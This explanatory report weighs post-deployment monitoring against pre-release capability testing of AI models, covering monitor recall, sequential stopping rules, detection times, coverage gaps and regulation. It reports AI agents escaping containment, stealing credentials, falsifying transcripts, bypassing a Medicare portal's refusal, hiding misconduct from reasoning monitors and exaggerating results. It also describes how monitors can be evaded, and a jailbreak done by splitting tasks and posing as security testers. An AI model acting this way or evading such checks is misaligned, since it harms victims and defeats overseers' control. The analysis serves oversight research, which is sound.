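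OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol found significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders know the system has improved but can't calculate how much a week without alerts should reassure them.

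### Reasoning that monitors can read

The same command can be routine maintenance or sabotage, so monitors often rely on the agent's written reasoning to tell them apart. Training can make that reasoning less useful. OpenAI has observed that when training penalizes a model for reasoning that reveals misconduct, the model may continue the misconduct but stop writing about it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training.

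This precaution may not be enough. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's concern about a decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, which is how well misconduct can be detected from what the model writes and does. OpenAI expected that if future models showed a similar decline, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

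Recall measured on an older model's transcripts may therefore overstate the monitor's recall on a newer model. A developer that kept using the old figure could conclude that behaviour had improved when the monitor was in fact missing more misbehaviour, because either change would reduce the number of alerts.

### Drift

A model's users also change, and so does the monitor when the developer updates it. Suppose that in the earlier example, more customers start doing security work and the first stage's false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. That would add 1,000 alarms a day, while a doubling of harmful cases would add only nine, so the number of alarms would be a poor measure of the harm.

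A developer can check for drift by running a fixed set of known cases through the monitor after every update, which shows whether it has become worse at catching them. Adding cases from each new model shows whether the monitor's old recall applies to that model. For common behaviours, the developer can also compare forecast rates with rates in real use, as OpenAI does with its simulated deployments.

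### Outside review

A developer that builds a monitor usually also chooses the test cases, and may overlook the same attacks in both tasks. Outside reviewers can try attacks the developer's staff did not consider. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in the summer of 2026 and found weaknesses, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

Diario TI notes that this was a pilot and that OpenAI could redact information it considered confidential. The reviewers examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, so their results cannot show how well the expanded version works. Outside review, like the developer's own checks, therefore has to be repeated after major changes.

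### Where the known cases come from

A developer can test a monitor for scams and hateful content on known cases collected from ordinary use, but earlier logs contain no examples of a dangerous ability that only the new model has. Somebody has to get the model to carry out the new kind of attack before anyone can check whether the monitor recognises it. Advocates of testing can therefore argue that monitoring depends on the adversarial testing it is meant to replace.

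Tests designed to provoke scheming can supply examples for testing a monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes situations that the company and Apollo Research built to provoke covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of cases, so a thousand runs would yield about 130 examples. By contrast, tens of millions of coding sessions produced no confirmed case of scheming, though the comparison is rough because covert actions are only a proxy for scheming. Further training reduced o3's rate to 0.4 percent, or about four examples per thousand runs, so testers have to work harder to obtain examples as a model's behavior improves.

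Another way to get known cases is to have a person or another model write synthetic transcripts. They can produce any number before release without running a dangerous test. This works well when the harm is visible in the request, since a request for ransomware looks much the same whichever model receives it. It works less well when the danger lies in how a new model acts, because the writer may not anticipate the behaviour. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to write a transcript in which hundreds of agents organised an attack through an internal software store.

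Planted cases test more of the system. Staff or contractors submit harmful tasks amid real traffic, without warning the people who respond to alerts, to see whether the monitor flags the tasks and whether anyone acts. A team can plant a recording of an attack by an older model. But to plant an attack that uses an ability only the new model has, the team must first get the new model to carry it out, which is adversarial testing even if it happens after release.

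Incidents provide realistic test cases that nobody had to invent. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, its strengthened monitors raised an alert well before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the attack began during one of OpenAI's own adversarial tests. OpenAI had also strengthened the monitors in response to that attack, so the replay was not an independent test of how they would handle the next one. Diario TI reports that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the result. About 700 agents joined the attack, but they were working together, so it gives much less information about recall than 700 separate attacks would.

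Other incidents count against the dependence argument. OpenAI found new failures during limited internal use of its long-running model and turned them into tests. In September, its monitors detected a model reaching the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be isolated. Neither case required an adversarial capability test. But both concern what a model did without being asked, and a developer that waits for incidents gets its first known case only after something has gone wrong.

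Anomaly detection can raise an alarm without known cases. AISI discovered its own accident through unusual network traffic, and Sheahan found unfamiliar misbehaviour by looking at how users reacted. But a developer needs known cases to interpret an absence of anomalies. An attacker who works slowly and imitates a security team may cause no anomalies, and nobody can know how often the detector would miss such an attack without trying it.

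The dependence argument is therefore strong for abilities that are new to a model, and weaker for familiar misuse and for misconduct that turns up in ordinary work. Testers may still be able to save effort by calibrating a monitor with a few dozen successful attacks, without finding the limits of what the model can do. They could also run those attacks after release, but until they did, the developer would have no measured recall for the new ability and could conclude little from the first weeks without an alert. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate methods, each with its own shortcomings.

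### Stopping a system as violations accumulate

A monitor can also assess a series of events together, even if no single event is conclusive. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) treats monitoring as a sequential test, which updates its conclusion after every task.

Singh considers an attacker who can interfere with what an AI agent reads. The attacker does nothing while evaluators assess the agent, and starts interfering once the agent has passed and nobody is checking any more. In an experiment with simulated banking tasks, the agent passed all 48 assessments. It then committed security violations in 96 of 192 tasks with the attacker active, and in none of the 191 tasks completed without the attacker.

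A stricter assessment would not solve this problem. If a sound system passes with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of additional violations is at least

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

where *H* is the number of unmonitored tasks after the assessment, and *v* and *p* are the violation rates with and without the attack. If the attack raises the rate from zero to 50 percent and sound systems pass 95 percent of the time, a thousand tasks would bring at least 475 additional violations. Changing the statistical test does not remove them. This is a good argument for continued monitoring, but it concerns assessments that passively observe behaviour. Testers who mounted the attack themselves could find out before release what it was able to do.

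Singh's monitor starts from a reference rate *p*₀, the highest violation rate that the developer regards as normal. After *t* tasks with *K* violations, it calculates how much better a higher rate *r* would explain the record:

(*r*/*p*₀)^*K* × ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*t* − *K*)

It averages this ratio over many values of *r* and permanently stops the system when the average reaches 1/α. If the normal rate never exceeds *p*₀, the chance of ever stopping a system that nobody has attacked is at most α, however often the developer checks. An ordinary significance test lacks this guarantee because repeating it after every task makes an eventual false alarm much more likely.

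A single value of *r* shows how the evidence builds up. With *p*₀ at 16.8 percent and *r* at 50 percent, each violation multiplies the ratio by about 3, and each clean task multiplies it by 0.6. If α is 5 percent, the system stops when the ratio reaches 20, which three violations in a row would exceed. An attacker can evade a test designed for only one rate by keeping violations less frequent, so Singh averages over many values of *r*.

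Singh also proves a limit on the damage an attacker could cause. With the same *p*₀ and α, the limit is about 22 violations above the reference rate in 100 tasks, or about 260 in 10,000. As a share of tasks, it falls from about 22 percent to under 3 percent.

In the live trial, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value. Each of 48 deployments was to run for 24 tasks. Monitoring reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, but it stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and cut the average number of completed tasks by about half, from 24 to 12.21. At the original violation rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations, so the shorter runs explain most but not all of the improvement. A monitor that looked for a single rate allowed an average of 4.71 violations. Neither monitor stopped any of 48 attack-free deployments, which is compatible with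 a false-alarm rate of up to about 6 percent.

These guarantees require a trustworthy record of which tasks ended in a violation. Agents that falsify their transcripts, as some did in July, could defeat a monitor that relies on those transcripts. Stopping the system also cannot undo an irreversible first violation.

The developer also needs evidence to set the reference rate. In an earlier banking experiment, 20 trials without an attack produced no violations. That was too few trials to rule out a violation rate as high as 16.8 percent, so Singh used that figure as the reference rate. An attacker could then cause about four violations in 24 tasks without exceeding it. A lower reference rate would allow an attacker fewer violations, but the developer would need more trials to justify it.

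When misuse is rare among millions of conversations, the precision of the alerts determines how quickly a sequential test can detect a change. In the earlier example, if harmful cases doubled, the first stage's count would rise from about 10,009 to 10,018 alarms a day. That count varies randomly by about 100 a day, so even with perfectly stable error rates, the increase would take about three years to become clear. After the second stage, the count would rise from 18 to 26, and the same change would become clear in about three days.

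## Whether monitoring sees enough and acts in time

A monitor can have excellent error rates and still be useless if its alerts arrive after the damage, or if attackers use a model it doesn't watch. Monitoring prevents a harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time from the first sign to irreversible harm

The time to detect runs from the first recognisable sign of trouble to an alert, and the time to respond runs from the alert until someone stops the activity. Even an instant alert does not prevent the damage if the first suspicious step causes it, or if staff see the alert and let the activity continue.

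### Three harms with different deadlines

Developers have the most time to act against large-scale fraud, because the harm builds up over time. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to write to its victims, cheats 200 people a day and would keep going for 60 days. If the developer closes the group's accounts after two days, there are 400 victims instead of 12,000. That prevents about 97 percent of the harm, provided the group doesn't move to another service. Thousands of similar messages also give the monitor many chances to detect the fraud.

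A network intrusion may take only hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) includes an example in which Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and get in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another example, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database. An alert within minutes could interrupt such an attack, but one the next morning would come too late.

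Some steps take only minutes. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's server returned internal secrets, and by 05:04 the agents had posted working credentials on their shared message board. No human could have responded to the upload in time, so OpenAI's staff could have prevented the theft only by acting on something the agents had done earlier.

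Help with a biological weapon involves the longest delay before the harm, yet it may be the hardest misuse for a developer to interrupt. Someone who got useful advice from a model might need months to act on it, and no log would record that work. Closing the account wouldn't take the advice back. The developer therefore has to act before the model sends its answer, so a filter that blocks the answer does more than a reviewer who reads it the next day. A late alert could still help the police, who would have those months to investigate, but they would first have to identify the user and separate the case from false alarms. The developer might never learn whether a flagged user meant any harm, which also makes it difficult to measure how well the monitor works.

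### How long detection and response have taken

Companies have published few detection times, and most come from OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

| Event | Time to detect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | First security alert two weeks before the break-in | Staff let the test continue |
| Replay of the same records with newer monitors | About 30 minutes after the escape | Not tested |
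| Escape from a training environment, September 2026 | 15 minutes | Human review began 3 minutes later |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | About eight weeks | OpenAI told the government nearly four weeks later |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, September 2025 | Unknown | Ten days of investigation and account closures |

OpenAI received alerts early enough to act before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not respond adequately. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the cyber test and saw that agents were using the internal software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI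 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after they had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Less than three hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets on OpenAI's systems, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in the first hours of 20 July, about half a day after the alert.

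OpenAI later replayed the records with its misalignment monitors, which had not been running during the original test. In the replay, Business Today reported, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own reconstruction, and it measures only detection. It can't show whether staff would have stopped the test, and on 27 June they had a live alert and did not stop it.

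The response would also depend on when the alert arrived, because OpenAI pages staff outside working hours only for frontier training, not for evaluations like this one. Someone who leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday and returns at 9 a.m. on Monday is away for 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. The actual break-in lasted from a Saturday to a Monday. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

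The September escape is better evidence of speed because it was a live incident. A model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment by using DNS queries, the lookups that normally turn website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models to strengthen containment. But the 18 minutes cover only the time until the review began, not the time until someone stopped the model. The incident also occurred during frontier training, so it does not show how quickly staff would respond to a nighttime alert from other work.

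Published times also leave out activity that no monitor examined. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's earlier internal system and found that the monitor started only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. A separate gap may have left about 10 percent of the coding traffic that the system was supposed to check unreviewed between May and July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers estimated the system was set up to cover only 75 to 94 percent of the work that agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models did inside OpenAI.

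The longest known delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June, while OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and spending, an agent requested information from a Medicare statistics portal. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal denied the request, and that the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. Australian officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

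OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older training and evaluation records. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies largely on the Guardian's reporting. Staff read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

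The government had not noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why the government's systems failed to detect it. Stored records eventually let OpenAI find the intrusion, but if the files had contained patient records, the agent would have had them for about eight weeks before anyone knew.

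### The espionage campaign in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002, its name for a group it described as sponsored by the Chinese state, is some of the best evidence that monitoring can reveal what skilled attackers are able to do with a model. The company detected the group's operation in mid-September 2025. The operators had built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a server or checking a password. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

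This deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, a pace no human operator could match. A monitor can flag that pace, but a more patient group could slow down to avoid detection.

By the time of detection, the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But the attackers had already stolen data, and in one of Anthropic's examples Claude had created a permanent backdoor account on a victim's system. Anthropic also found signs that the operators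 had passed lasting access to other teams, which closing the Claude accounts would not have cut off.

Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went undetected. They also can't tell how many of the other targets escaped because Anthropic intervened and how many escaped because the attacks on them had failed.

The logs contained direct evidence of capability. Claude found and exploited flaws, moved through networks and sorted stolen data at real organisations, whereas AISI's simulated network had no defenders. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a case Anthropic had identified that June, people still closely directed the operation. The company had expected such abilities to develop but was surprised by how quickly they did.

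The investigation also showed that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. A test on a simulated network might have revealed the same exaggeration, but probably not how much it would hinder a real espionage team.

This case counts in favour of monitoring, since developers can learn things from a determined attacker that are hard to reproduce in a test. Claude may be capable of more than the case showed, because the operators had to disguise their requests and relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. The evidence also came from attacks that had already succeeded. Testers could have given Claude similar tools and a simulated target before release, and learned at least part of this without any victims.

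### Use that no monitor sees

Anthropic was able to investigate GTG-1002 because the group used Claude through Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had logs to read. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate uses a general index of ability, so the gap in cyberattack or biology may differ. If the gap in those areas is similar, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its logs may have only a few months before people can get the same ability from an unmonitored model.

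Other kinds of use are partly or wholly invisible too, and capability tests help with them to different degrees:

| How people use the model | What the developer can see | What a capability test before release can add |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nothing | An estimate of what the user could do, if testers also retrained the model |
| Copy that a customer runs or retrains | Whatever the customer shares | The same estimate, before the developer hands over the copy |
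| Stolen copy | Nothing | A reason to protect the files more strictly beforehand |
| Traffic that the developer has agreed not to store | Live activity, with little or no history | Grounds for deciding which customers may have such an agreement |
| Attack spread over several companies' services | One part of the attack | The ability of each model, but not of the combination |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement methods for governing AI in use. For fifteen, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But Ansari found that this readiness holds only when the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining can remove the controls built into a model, although controls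 on the platform around it may survive. The readiness ratings involve judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

Monitoring has gaps even on the developer's own servers, partly because of privacy agreements. The version of OpenAI's monitor for outside customers covers requests with tools made through one programming interface, the Responses API, but not through another, Chat Completions. Some customers also have agreements that OpenAI will keep none of their data, so the monitor may have little context for judging their requests. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by rereading old records, which it can't do for these customers. They have good reasons to want such agreements, and Ansari notes that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking a training run does not.

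An attacker who divides the work among several companies' models can exploit a similar gap. GTG-1002's operators hid their purpose by splitting their attacks into small tasks, but they sent those tasks to one company, Anthropic, which could piece them together. If they had used one company's model to scan networks and another's to write exploits, each company would have seen only part of the attack. Companies can narrow this gap by warning one another, as Anthropic did after it discovered the campaign, but only once someone has recognised the attack.

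These gaps combine with missed cases and slow responses:

share of harm prevented = coverage × recall × share of alerts that people act on in time

Coverage means the share of harmful use that passes through a monitor. Suppose coverage is 60 percent, the monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful cases that pass through it, and staff stop half of the flagged cases in time. Monitoring then prevents 27 percent of the harm. Flagging 99 percent of those cases would increase this only to about 30 percent, while acting on every alert in time would double it to 54 percent. A developer can't use the share of all its traffic that it monitors as its coverage figure, because attackers who know where the monitors are will prefer to work elsewhere.

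### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine has long combined tests before approval with surveillance afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32 percent) had a safety event, which the researchers defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or a safety communication from the agency. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

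Clinical trials miss these problems partly because they are small and short. Most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case, while a million patients would produce about a hundred cases. Surveillance can also detect harms that take years to appear.

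But all 222 medicines had already been approved, and only three were later withdrawn. The 32 percent figure therefore measures what surveillance adds to trials, and it can't be used to estimate how many patients would have been harmed if companies had sold every experimental drug and waited for reports.

The comparison with drug safety monitoring works best for a model's unwanted behaviour in everyday use, which resembles a side effect, and poorly for deliberate misuse. Patients who fall ill usually have a reason to tell a doctor, whereas attackers conceal what they are doing and their victims may not know that an AI model was involved. Attackers may also seek out the systems that are monitored least, while side effects occur regardless of how closely regulators are watching. A manufacturer can stop selling a dangerous drug and recall the remaining stock, but a developer cannot recall a downloaded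 model or a working exploit.

Drug regulators can also wait for evidence because the product stays the same. Reports from a medicine's fourth year on the market are about the same substance that patients took in the first year. AI developers replace their models much faster. The data OpenAI used for its deployment simulations ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models.

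## When monitoring can stand in for part of a new round of testing

AI developers update their models every few months, so they must often decide how much of an old test result still applies. Suppose testers examined a model thoroughly and found that it fell well short of a capability threshold. Its developer has monitored it since, has found nothing alarming, and now wants to release a slightly improved version. Repeating every test near the threshold would take weeks of expert work and would probably confirm what the developer already believes.

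### How far an old result carries over

The developer can rely on the old result if

gain from the update + allowance for better elicitation < margin below the threshold

Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks. The old model scored 20 percent after thorough elicitation, which leaves a margin of 40 points. The developer sets aside 15 of those points for methods that outsiders may discover later, so an update may gain up to 25. Quick automated tests suggest this update gained 3 points, and at most 8 after allowing for error. That is below 25, so the developer can reasonably skip the slow tests.

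Monitoring can help check only one of these quantities, the allowance for better elicitation. It can't measure how much the new version gained, because nobody has used that version yet, so the developer has to run at least the quick tests. If logs of the old version show that a user completed a task the model failed in testing, the allowance was probably too small and the developer should test again. If no user has done so, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone tried, so the logs are seldom a good reason to test less.

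Small gains also add up. Four updates that might each have gained 8 points could together have gained 32, more than the 25 available, even though each looked harmless compared with the version before it. The developer therefore has to compare every update with the last version that testers fully examined.

### How much monitoring adds

The developer's estimate may still be wrong. Whether it can then limit the damage depends on four further conditions: the harm is reversible, the monitor covers all use of the model, someone has measured the monitor's error rates, and the developer can withdraw the update. The risk added by skipping the tests is roughly

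chance that the update crosses the threshold × harm if it does × (1 − share of harm prevented)

Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, in which the monitor covered 60 percent of harmful use and staff acted on half the alerts in time, monitoring prevented 27 percent of the harm, so the added risk is 0.73 thousandths of the harm. If coverage, recall and timely response were each 90 percent, the added risk would be 0.27 thousandths. A wider margin that cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 would reduce it to 0.1 thousandths even without monitoring. The case for skipping a test therefore has to rest mostly on the margin, though good monitoring is still worth having.

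### A minor update and an open-weight release

In one hypothetical release, a developer gives a chat model it hosts on its own servers a few more weeks of training to make it friendlier and more accurate. In another, a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model that is very good at hacking.

| Condition | Minor update to the hosted chat model | New open-weight model with strong cyber ability |
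|---|---|---|
| Small change in capability | Met, if quick tests confirm it and the update adds no new tools | Not met |
| Wide margin below the threshold | Met: 20 percent against a threshold of 60 | Not met: the model is near or above the threshold |
| Reversible harm | Met for most everyday failures | Not met: nobody can recall a working exploit |
| Full log coverage | Nearly met, except for customers whose data the developer may not store | Not met once people run their own copies |
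| Calibrated monitor | Met, if the monitor still catches known cases in the new version's transcripts | Not met: downloaded copies have no monitor |
| Power to withdraw the model | Met: the developer can restore the old version | Not met |

For the chat model, the developer could skip the weeks of expert-led attacks and the longest tests on simulated networks. It should still run quick tests in each dangerous field on a version that doesn't refuse, because a change in how often the model refuses could hide a change in what it can do. It should also retry the hardest tasks that the old version nearly completed, and replay attacks from its logs against the new safeguards. Customers whose data the developer can't store could keep the old version for a few weeks. If a user then succeeds at something the model failed in testing, the developer can restore the old version for everyone and run the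 full tests.

The answer on reversible harm holds only if the capability estimate is right. The developer therefore needs a wider margin for error in that estimate for biological weapons than for fraud, because it can't take back help with a biological weapon.

An update that looks minor can also fail these conditions. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was only a newer version of an existing model, but its predecessor had already taken over AISI's simulated network, so the newer version had no margin left.

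The open-weight model meets none of the conditions. If its developer hosted it for a few months before publishing the weights, they would probably learn something about its unwanted behaviour but, as with gpt-oss, little about what it could do after retraining. Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, publishing weights can make an earlier assessment inapplicable even if the model hasn't changed. The policy also gives the release of weights as an example of when testers should retrain the model.

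### Europe's code of practice

The most detailed public rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers may follow it to show that they comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover the most capable general-purpose models.

Under the code, a developer completes a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Its testers must elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could, and the code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. After release, the developer monitors the model and runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified. If a planned change, such as further training or new tools, would seriously undermine its earlier case for safety, the developer must complete another full assessment before releasing the change to customers. It may reuse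 any part of the old assessment that still applies.

The code also has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
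- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The developer of such a model still has to do its own assessment, but it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or send regulators a new report every six months. Few frontier models could qualify, since most score higher than their predecessors.

One weakness in the standard for reference models is that a model released before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the full assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The code also doesn't clearly prevent a developer from taking a model that qualified by comparison and using it as the reference for the next one, which could let small gains add up.

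A clean monitoring record can't qualify a new model for this lighter treatment or excuse it from the benchmarks, but monitoring can end the treatment. If monitoring gives the developer reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The code also treats some adversarial testing as part of monitoring, because after release developers must give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the lighter duties. Under the code, monitoring follows testing and can trigger more of it, but a developer may do less only because of an earlier test.

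### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since passed a third law, SB 315, on the same template. All three require large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In California and Illinois, a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

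These laws leave the choice of tests to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. An earlier text of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires each large developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could apparently write a framework under which monitoring reduces or even replaces the testing of small updates. The developer would still have to assess whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, and it would have no logs of that model's public use.

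The states differ in how closely anyone would examine such a framework:

- In California, a developer describes how it "approaches" each subject, in the wording that Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces. The law also omits the annual outside audits that an earlier California bill would have required, as ZwillGen notes.
- In New York, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A new state office can also make further rules.
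- In Illinois, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this as the most significant difference from the other two laws.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. If the framework lets monitoring replace a test, the auditor can confirm that the monitoring took place but doesn't have to find out what the model can do.

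The earlier Illinois text also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. It sets no minimum standard for how hard developers must look for such incidents.

### When developers' own policies require a new test

METR compared the policies that companies had published by December 2025. They differ in what prompts a new assessment:

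| Developer | What prompts a new or deeper assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, replaced in February 2026) | A gain on risk-related tests equivalent to four times the effective computing power in training, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance that a new or updated model reaches a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report doesn't address |
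| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Microsoft | Preliminary tests at least every six months, with deeper ones for any model that shows frontier capabilities |
| Amazon | Any major update that could meaningfully improve the model's underlying capabilities |
| Naver | A quarterly schedule, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
| G42 | Preliminary tests that cannot rule out a dangerous ability |

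Most of these companies use a small test to decide whether a large one is necessary. Anthropic's old policy, which stated this rule most plainly, required no further testing of a model that fell below both triggers. It compared each model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, so that small gains across several models would be counted together. G42 instead presumes a model is safe if it scores below another company's model that evaluators have definitively placed under the threshold.

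The time-based triggers take into account that elicitation improves, and OpenAI's policy treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

None of these triggers lets a company skip a test because its logs have shown no problems. OpenAI's policy also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability, and the company can recognise such an increase before release only by testing the update at least briefly.

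### Government testers

Test results from a closely related model are stronger evidence if someone other than the developer produced them. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had already completed more than 40 evaluations, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these agreements build on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the number of developers to five.

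Edwards reports that the new agreements let government evaluators test models before release and again after deployment, in classified settings if necessary. Evaluators who tested the original model can rerun the same tasks on an update and measure the gain in capability directly.

Executive Order 14409, which followed in June, focuses on cyberattacks. It directs national security agencies to build a classified set of tests and to identify "covered frontier models" that meet a classified threshold. The government then asks developers who choose to participate for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside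 check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also can't judge how far below it a model fell, which makes it harder to justify in public replacing part of a new round of testing with monitoring.

Britain's AISI tests models before deployment under voluntary agreements, and in autumn 2026 its access came into doubt. The Indian Express recounts September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including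 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

If AISI misses one model in a series, it loses the baseline for judging the next. It would then have to test the later model in full or rely on American results that it may not be allowed to see. It could test the public version after release, but testing a model with safeguards in place would reveal less about its full ability.

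### Models that are already dangerous

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold has no margin left to rely on, so it has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low and that it will notice and respond if they stop doing so. This argument is called a misuse safety case, and Joshua Clymer and co-authors worked out an example in 2025. A red team measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer uses that measurement to estimate the risk, and updates the estimate while the model is in use.

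Suppose experts need 100 hours to find a working way past the safeguards, and the developer estimates the risk stays acceptable as long as this takes more than 40 hours. After release, the developer keeps a red team working and pays outsiders who report new methods. It decides in advance to strengthen the safeguards if the time needed falls to 60 hours. If that time is then falling by 5 hours a week, the developer has four weeks to do so before it reaches 40 hours.

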